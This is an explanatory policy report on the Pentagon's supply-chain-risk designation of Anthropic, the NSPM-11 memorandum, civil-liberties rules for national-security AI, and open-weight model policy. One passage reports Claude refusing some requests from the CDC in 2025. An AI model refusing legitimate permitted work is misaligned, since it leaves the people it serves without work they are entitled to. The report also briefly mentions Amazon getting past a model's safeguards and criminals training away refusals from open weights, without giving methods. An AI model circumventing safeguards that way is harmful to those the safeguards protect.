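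Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, because it was applying a different law that requires no bad motive. That difference reconciles the courts' readings of the statutes but not their constitutional rulings, since the D.C. Circuit rejected the free-speech and due-process claims that Anthropic had won on in San Francisco.

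Some evidence supports the majority's fear. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice, but a refusal at the wrong moment could do harm whatever its motive. However, every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If building in restrictions is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any of them, including OpenAI for its safety layer. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, largely because of things Anthropic had said.

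On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

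On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rules, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies may use it.

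### The contract terms in NSPM-11

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump turned the Pentagon's worry into a policy for all suppliers. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, he told agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Nobody may "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to secure this "through contractual clauses or other means". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums up the demand as no "kill switches".

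The requirement's effect depends on where a model runs. If the Pentagon holds a copy on its own machines, the developer can't change it or shut it off, and judging by the evidence in San Francisco, Anthropic already met the requirement. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can cut off a customer or replace the model overnight. To comply, the supplier would have to give up that control or deliver a copy.

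It is less clear whether the memorandum's ban on kill switches covers usage limits. Anthropic's two bans were promises by the Pentagon that the company could not technically enforce or see being broken. A promise is not obviously a "capability to prevent use". A refusal trained into the model comes closer, since it does stop the work. So the memorandum would not by itself have settled the February dispute, which was more about permission than technical control.

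Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may terminate a contract for default, meaning the supplier broke it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum also directs agencies to buy from several suppliers, because a supplier's refusal is more serious when an agency depends on that supplier alone.

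The phrase "pattern of conduct" is hard to apply. Most of the policies in question are instructions to agencies, such as adopting AI quickly and making the best models widely available, and it is uncertain how a company would violate them. A firm that disabled a deployed system twice would plainly show such a pattern, and one that repeatedly declined to sell without usage limits might. The White House text doesn't require a warning or a hearing first, and it creates no rights that a supplier could enforce in court.

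Free-speech law still applies to such terminations, although the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. It may drop a contractor over the contractor's speech if the government's interest in running its operations outweighs the contractor's right to speak. In the San Francisco case, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

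### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The next supplier's limits may also be less appealing than Anthropic's. If a developer with many customers in China forbade the use of its model in a war over Taiwan, many people who admire Anthropic's limits would want the Pentagon to override that one. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

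But this is an argument for buying elsewhere. If the Pentagon can get what it needs from another supplier, a company that won't sell on its terms has not taken over a military decision. The government answered that ordinary procurement rules couldn't deal with Claude inside another contractor's product. Michael didn't mention that problem in his memo, and Judge Lin noted existing rules that restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has excluded. The government's answer is stronger if only one company makes a model that is good enough. In that case the government does depend on one supplier, but NSPM-11's preference for several suppliers addresses that more directly than calling the company an adversary.

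It is also an overstatement to say that "elected officials" decide what is lawful. Congress has not voted on either of the disputed uses as a contract term, and in practice the executive's own lawyers interpret the surveillance and weapons rules that bind it. Part of what Anthropic said was engineering advice, similar to an aircraft maker publishing a maximum load. The manufacturer isn't claiming a veto over air strikes, and a general would be unwise to treat the limit as insubordination.

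Anthropic's side argues that the government used a power meant for foreign saboteurs to punish an American company for disagreeing. The public record supports the claim about motive well, since Trump and Hegseth explained themselves at length on social media before the written justification appeared. The claim that the power was meant for foreign saboteurs is weaker. Its best evidence is the history of the 2010 law, but two of three appeals judges thought the 2018 law was broad enough to cover an honest domestic supplier. If the government acted out of spite but within a loosely written statute, Congress would have a reason to rewrite the statute.

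The evidence that the designation deters other companies from setting limits is mostly prediction. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the designation would chill professional debate. Judge Lin's order doesn't name a company that gave up a limit because of it. Anthropic's loss of customers is better evidence, because it shows that a designation can drive away business unrelated to the military, even if a court later strikes it down.

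The deterrent is probably weakest for a company whose model the government badly wants. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos in April, while the designation under the 2018 law was in force. A start-up whose model the Pentagon could easily replace would lack that protection and might not be able to afford two lawsuits.

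## Civil liberties in national-security uses of AI

Anthropic wanted its contract to ban mass surveillance because it doubted that a promise to obey the law would be enough. Whether that doubt was reasonable depends on the rules for AI on intelligence and military computers. Those rules were already looser than those for the rest of the government, and in June 2026 Trump rescinded the most detailed of them.

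### Outside the ordinary rules

Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Before an agency uses AI in decisions that seriously affect people, such as who gets a benefit, it must test the system and assess the risks. People harmed by a decision should be able to have a human review it and, where appropriate, to appeal. These requirements don't apply to AI in national security systems, which include systems used for intelligence and military operations and those that handle classified information. Payroll systems don't count as national security systems, even at the Pentagon.

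The exemption depends on which computer system runs the AI, not on how the AI affects people. If an analyst searched the same travel records with the same model on two networks, one exempt and one ordinary, these protections would apply only to the search on the ordinary network.

Secrecy makes mistakes hard to challenge. To sue in federal court, a person must show an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their calls or was certain to do so. Someone wrongly flagged by a model has the same problem, and may not know that a model was used. If she gets into court, the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep the evidence out.

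### The framework of 2024

Biden's officials tried to fill the gap with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion to NSM-25. FedScoop described it as a national-security version of the process other agencies already followed. Stars and Stripes (2024) mentioned mass surveillance and lethal autonomous devices among the possible dangers of government AI.

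The framework banned nine kinds of use. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervisors. A human had to stay "in the loop" for the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Words such as "solely" left agencies some discretion. An agency that tracked a man because he went to protests and had also travelled to a hostile country could say it wasn't tracking him solely for protesting.

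"High-impact" uses were allowed but carried extra duties. These uses included labelling someone a suspected terrorist or other national-security threat where the label could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status. Before such a use, the agency had to write down the system's purpose, benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions, look for unlawful discrimination, train the operators and arrange human oversight. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks.

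Under the White House framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these duties, but not the bans, for up to a year, and could then renew the waiver. The officer had to consult civil liberties staff and find in writing that the duty would increase risks to privacy or safety, gravely damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency head and the national security adviser would be told of each waiver within three days, and the public would get a yearly count.

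The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center objected to the waivers and to letting agencies police themselves. The framework's text supports their objections. The officer who granted a waiver worked for the agency that wanted it, and "unacceptable impediment" could describe almost any delay during a busy operation. A system's independent reviewer only had to be someone outside the team that developed it, and even that was required only "to the extent practicable". The framework also gave no one a right to sue. It did, however, require officials to write down their reasons, which an investigator could read later.

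The framework's effectiveness is hard to judge. Agencies had 180 days to begin following the high-impact practices, so the deadline was in April 2025, three months after Trump took office. His administration therefore had to carry them out, and his White House later condemned NSM-25 as a burden.

### What NSPM-11 changed

The framework was rescinded with NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, as "associated guidance". The White House text of NSPM-11 replaces it with a single paragraph on accountability. National-security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". They must always use AI consistently with the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for this.

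| | Framework of 2024 | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine specific kinds | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Uses with extra scrutiny | "High-impact" uses | No such category |
| Before use | Risk assessment, realistic tests, check for discrimination | Tests of security and function |
| Human control | Oversight of AI-based decisions, training against over-reliance | Systems must be "controllable", and commanders are accountable |
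| Exceptions | One-year waivers, renewable | Only for contracts with suppliers that agencies would otherwise have to drop |
| Records | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, log of waivers | Left to a later policy |
| Complaints | Procedures required, anonymous where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Right to sue | None | None |

The ban on censorship is stricter in one respect than the one in Biden's framework, which forbade only "unlawfully" suppressing speech. Most of the other changes loosen the rules.

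The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) criticized the memorandum four days after Trump signed it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that the memorandum gives agencies a goal but little information on how to reach it. EPIC's summary of the earlier documents, *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI*, had credited the framework with providing those details.

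EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since these protections cover many noncitizens too. A presidential memorandum can't take away constitutional or statutory rights, so the wording probably doesn't change anyone's legal rights, but it may influence whom officials consider when they write guidance. The framework had singled out asylum and immigration decisions for special care.

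Some of the lost duties may return. Trump gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems, until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on how agencies govern AI in them. The policy should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", which could bring back risk assessments and perhaps some form of appeal. Until it takes effect, neither M-25-21 nor the framework applies, so these systems have no general AI rules beyond the memorandum itself. NSPM-11 mentions publication for some other documents it orders, but not for this policy. A classified annex was due on the same day. Such an annex is not new, since the White House text of NSM-25 also refers to one.

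Older laws still apply. A 2007 statute requires the main security agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers, handle complaints from the public and report regularly to Congress. The framework had relied on these officers for much of its oversight. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what agencies do with files on citizens and permanent residents, although intelligence agencies can exempt many of theirs. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires court approval for many wiretaps inside the country. But Congress wrote these laws before agencies had such models, and they don't replace the framework's inventory, discrimination check or count of waivers.

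### One search under both regimes

Suppose an intelligence agency buys location records for a million phones in the United States from a data broker. An analyst asks a model to find people whose movements suggest they are meeting a foreign spy. Twenty of the phones belong to people who are. The model flags 18 of those phones, but it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000 innocent people. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people flagged are meeting a spy, even though the model classifies 99.9 per cent of the phones correctly.

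Neither regime requires the agency to get a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one when police demand a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the requirement applied to data it bought commercially, a question *Carpenter* did not settle.

Under the framework, a lot would have depended on whether the search was high-impact. It presumably was if a flag could put someone on a watch list or get someone fired, because the agency would then be classifying that person as a national-security threat. The agency might have answered that the flags were only leads for an analyst to check, but that would be hard to accept with more than 1,000 names, because the model's flags would in practice determine whom the agency investigated.

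If the search did count, approval would still have come from inside the agency. Someone outside the development team would have evaluated the system if practicable and sent the result to a board of senior officials. The agency's chief AI officer could have waived the evaluation if the agency was in a hurry. The agency would have kept a written risk assessment and listed the use in its yearly inventory for the national security adviser. An analyst with concerns could have taken them to the civil liberties officer. The people on the list would not have been notified, because the framework's notification rules covered only federal personnel.

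Under NSPM-11, no particular official has to approve the search. The agency head is responsible for keeping it legal, but the ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't stop the agency if its lawyers think it may buy and search the data. The agency must test that the software works, and those tests should reveal false alarms, but the memorandum doesn't require the agency to weigh them against the benefits. The new policy determines what the agency must record. The analyst can still go to the civil liberties officer or the inspector general, since both positions exist by statute.

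The people on the list know equally little under both regimes. The difference would become apparent later, if an investigator asked why the agency had trusted the model and found no written answer.

### Weapons and targeting

The framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of War). Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it has never been clear what level is appropriate.

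NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September for a revised directive. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly-fire deaths from autonomous systems (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. No revision seems to have been publicly announced since.

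In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that humans currently initiate these actions, but that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

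A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with the doctrine, because the new chapter is about the future. But outsiders can't easily check, because the Pentagon hasn't released the document, although it is unclassified. The Pentagon posted earlier editions online, sometimes after freedom-of-information requests.

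NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the framework's rule on casualty estimates, so AI systems that make these estimates now need only the general testing that every system gets. The Israeli algorithm used in Gaza shows why a specific rule was useful. It estimated the number of people by counting phones, so it missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was switched off. A general test might confirm that such a program counts phones correctly without checking whether phones are a good measure of people.

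### The administration's case

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and declares civil liberties "non-negotiable". It relies on a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to the soldier.

This argument has some merit. A long list of duties can turn into form-filling, in which each office signs its part and nobody feels responsible for the result. A commander who will personally answer for a bad strike has a good reason to ask whether the software works. The framework also allowed waivers, so agencies could set aside its protections when they most wanted to use a risky system.

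Outside readers have disagreed about how big the change is. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) saw a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* was favourable. Two experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations were also fairly positive about the text. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found more continuity than change in the actual policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the text treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements.

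Both men had doubts about who would enforce the ban. Nguyen wrote that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance, and asked Congress to put the ban into law. Horowitz warned that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to do so. Accountability also depends on someone finding out what happened, which NSPM-11 does little to ensure.

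### Secret uses of opaque models

Secrecy hides what national-security agencies do, and the AI models they use are opaque, so even officials inside the agencies may not be able to explain a result. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national-security lawyer, calls this combination a "double black box" in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025).

In the phone example, a cleared inspector could see a woman's name on the list, but the inspector and the analyst might both be unable to explain why the model put it there. Engineers at the company that built the model might have a better idea, but they probably couldn't see the data. So it is quite possible that no one knows both what the agency did and why the model answered as it did.

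Deeks doubts that Congress and the courts can manage this alone, so she also looks to officials inside the executive branch and to less traditional checks, such as technology companies and foreign allies. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes companies a less promising check than they were when she wrote.

People can measure how often a model is wrong without understanding how it works, so opacity is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. An inspector could run the phone search on people the agency has already cleared and count the false alarms. But she would need access to the system and its test records.

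AI may also start to influence what stays secret. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported in October that a Pentagon memo blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". AI could speed up the release of documents that now wait for years, but it could also withhold too much, for reasons that nobody can readily explain.

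### Who can still check

Inspectors general probably have the best access. They work inside the agencies, can demand records, and report to Congress as well as to the agency head. The defence secretary can stop some investigations on national-security grounds but has to tell Congress. Inspectors general have been less independent since Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. An inspector general who upsets the White House now has good reason to fear dismissal.

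The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with up to five members, can review classified counterterrorism programs. Trump removed three members in January 2025, leaving the board with one member and without the quorum it needs to begin new inquiries as a body. Its mandate centres on terrorism, so even a full board might be unable to review a search for contacts of foreign spies.

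Courts can act when a secret use of AI comes up in an ordinary case. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires prosecutors to tell defendants when they use evidence from wiretaps under the act, and the defendants can then ask a judge to exclude the evidence. But the act requires no such notice for data bought from a broker. If investigators used an AI model's list only to decide whom to watch, the defendant might never learn that the list existed.

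Congress has the strongest powers because it can write the missing rules itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put AI provisions into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, manual controls in case of failure, and records of how they selected targets. It would also make the Pentagon keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, which would put part of Biden's nuclear rule into law. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills from Democratic senators. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

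The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. The Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, once they control both chambers in January. Companies hold many of the records that would show how an agency uses their models. In November Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to a news brief published with Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A committee can still subpoena a company, but the administration will usually know what the committee is looking for before the company answers.

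## Open research and open-weight models

Scientists outside the government can also check AI models if they can get access to them and publish what they find. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards lets other researchers repeat the attack and helps developers fix the weakness, but criminals can read it too. Scientists usually accept that risk because mistakes tend to persist when nobody else can check the work. Security officials usually restrict whatever an adversary could use, with exceptions for people who need it.

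The conflict is hardest to settle for a model's weights. Customers of a closed model can only send it prompts and read the answers. Researchers who have the weights can study the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Criminals can use the same access to train away the model's refusals, which Hedlin (2026) says is often easy in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. When Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could add a new filter for every user. If Fable had been an open model, Anthropic could only have offered a safer version, and users could have kept the old one.

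### Policy on weights

In his 2023 order, Biden asked for a study of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a part of the Commerce Department that advises on communications policy, carried it out. In July 2024, it recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems" (NTIA, 2024).

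NTIA based its recommendations on marginal risk, which is the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to existing dangers. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a closed model, the marginal risk is small, even if the help is alarming. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) contrasts this approach with assessing the general risks of AI.

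NTIA did not claim to have shown that open weights were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" and that it had little insight into future models. NTIA wanted officials to collect evidence, by compelling audits and disclosures where appropriate, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models were fairly close to this kind of monitoring until officials stopped CAISI from publishing them.

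In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting rule. BIS exempted freely available weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, so a company needed no licence to publish such a model's weights worldwide, even though it could need one to send them to a data center abroad if it kept the model private.

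The threshold could also rise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS did not control a closed model if it was trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be controlled. Restricting a closed model's weights achieves little when an equally capable model is publicly available. But the published model could have used more computing power and still been worse at hacking.

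The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. In its AI Action Plan that July, it promised to encourage open models while leaving each developer to decide whether to publish. Its main reasons were that start-ups and researchers need models they can adapt, and that open models could become standards for business and science around the world. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Washington had come to see geostrategic value in such models, while governments had done little about the risks.

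By September 2026, most of the capable open models were Chinese. That month the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said sanctions were possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Meanwhile, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

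The administration's support for American open models also seemed limited. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, pointed out that the White House had left open models off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

In November, officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. They had not restricted or punished any Chinese developer, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Reuters had also found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

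A House report that month warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this warning vague because any AI system could have hidden flaws. He approves of how the delivery company DoorDash uses a Chinese model, treating everything it produces as untrusted. DoorDash also checks its model files with cryptographic hashes, short numbers computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer published, but not whether the developer trained the model to misbehave.

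The government's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 reportedly covers only closed models, although testing before release matters more for open models, which nobody can withdraw afterward. A commentary on Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want, so they can cooperate against theft and other threats, in return for publishing capable open models on a schedule, after independent risk tests.

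### How much time a restriction buys

Marginal risk is the right measure, but it depends on what a model is compared with. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that is slightly more dangerous than the last. Each release adds little risk compared with its predecessor, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything officials would have accepted at the start. The rising threshold in the January 2025 rule had the same weakness.

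There is also little direct evidence of what publishing weights adds. The 2026 laboratory trial of novices could not measure this because it did not compare open models with closed ones.

The lag between open and closed models is more informative. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI's results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 imply a gap of about four months in cyber ability and six in general ability, measured from the release of the American models it matched.

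If the British estimate holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the same dangerous hacking skill as a closed model about four to seven months after the closed model acquires it. Keeping the closed model from the public can't delay access to the skill any longer than that. An open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have appeared between August and November. Western intelligence agencies expected a similar timeline. In June, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued jointly with agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to be broadly available within the year, whatever AI companies did to restrict them.

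Restricting American open models would often achieve even less. If an American company would release an open model with a certain capability in March and a Chinese company would do so in May, stopping the American release delays the capability's open availability by two months. If the Chinese company would be first, there is no delay, and this may be the usual case because most of the best open models come from China. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would merely lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese ones.

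These estimates are only as reliable as the benchmarks behind them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* is less precise, reporting that most assessments put China either level with the new American models in cyber capability or slightly less than a year behind. The gap might also widen if American companies stopped others from distilling their models. That would be a reason to guard closed models better, but not to ban open ones.

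The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Four months is a long time for a cloud company that can fix its software in days. It helps a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates much less, and it helps very little if the remedy is to replace encryption throughout the economy, which takes years.

### The nuclear precedent

The strictest American precedent for controlling research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. It covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and some data on making and using nuclear materials. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because they are secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen works them out without seeing a classified document. They remain secret unless the government declassifies them.

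The government tested this power in court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication, reasoning that wrongly blocking the article would limit the magazine's freedom for a time, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper published a letter with similar information. The government dropped its case before an appeals court could rule, so it remains uncertain how far the Constitution allows the born-secret rule.

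The analogy with nuclear secrecy supports restriction in one respect, because private researchers who mean no harm can produce dangerous knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act also already affects AI research, since its wording is broad enough to cover a nuclear weapon design written by a model. Sharing such data can be a crime if the person has reason to believe it will injure the United States. Independent researchers therefore have good reason to leave it to the Energy Department to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge.

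The Atomic Energy Act has serious problems as a template for AI policy in general. Congress could define nuclear weapons data fairly clearly, but a general-purpose model learns to break into software partly from the same code it learns to write software from. A law that classified dangerous weights from the moment they were created would also restrict many harmless abilities.

Nuclear secrecy was also easier to maintain because a stolen bomb design is of limited use without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to guard. Someone with a hacking model needs only computers, so leaked weights are more dangerous than a leaked design, and secrecy is a poorer defence once a leak has happened. Advanced chips are probably the nearest equivalent to plutonium. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls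 can still work at the right "chokepoints", even though developers lose control of published weights. The nuclear analogy is somewhat better for biological weapons, because an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as advice.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in August 1949. The American program was secret, and its lead lasted four years, while the gap between open and closed AI models is a matter of months.

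### The cryptography precedent

American law once treated strong encryption as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley used the university's idle computers to find such a key in three and a half hours. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use stronger encryption to hide from American intelligence. Companies replied that customers would buy it from foreign firms instead.

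Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the idea. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. The rules let officials refuse a licence almost at will, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not provide for court review.

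After the full court withdrew that decision, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 to let people publish encryption source code online once they had told officials where to find it. Bernstein continued his lawsuit against the remaining rules until 2003, when a judge dismissed it after the government said it did not intend to enforce them against his research. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands.

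Open weights resemble encryption software in that private developers make both, copies cost almost nothing, foreign alternatives are available, and both have many legitimate uses. The 1990s export rules on encryption did lasting damage to American security. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use weak "export-grade" encryption, which developers had never removed from their software.

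The comparison between open-weight models and strong encryption is weaker in the dangers they pose. Encryption mainly protects information. It helped some criminals hide, but it couldn't be used to break into a hospital's network. A model that can hack can both find flaws for defenders and exploit them for attackers.

The legal argument is also weaker for weights than for source code. The *Bernstein* judges emphasised that people can read source code, and they did not hold that all software is speech. Nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them in the same way. Researchers do study and exchange weights as part of their scientific work, and a developer could argue that this is enough to protect them, but no appeals court seems to have decided the question. A research paper, a description of a jailbreak or the code used to train a model would have a much stronger claim to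 protection, because restricting these would be closer to what the judges rejected.

An arrangement that preceded the *Bernstein* dispute may be a better guide for research papers. In the late 1970s the NSA worried that academic cryptographers would publish results useful to foreign governments. In 1981 a group of academics, convened with the agency's encouragement, recommended that authors voluntarily send it their papers before publication. The agency could suggest changes, but authors could ignore them. Academic cryptography flourished afterwards, and the systems that protect online banking came largely out of public research. The review was tolerable partly because authors could refuse it without penalty. AI developers who remember June 2026 may doubt that the same is true of the government's present scheme.

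### Foreign researchers and independent testers

Export law mostly does not cover published research. It also exempts "fundamental research", meaning scientific work whose results the researchers intend and are free to publish. As a result, an American laboratory can post a model's weights for anyone to download, but may need a licence to show unpublished, controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States.

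The June licence order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how disruptive that distinction can be, since it barred even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The National Law Review advised companies to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the two models and to prepare for similar orders on other models. A large company can do that, but it would be harder for a university group that has many foreign students and shares code with collaborators abroad. Another article on Tech Policy Press warns that broad and ambiguous controls could break up this kind of collaboration and lead allies to build their own systems. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues wanted vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, which would at least consider more than nationality.

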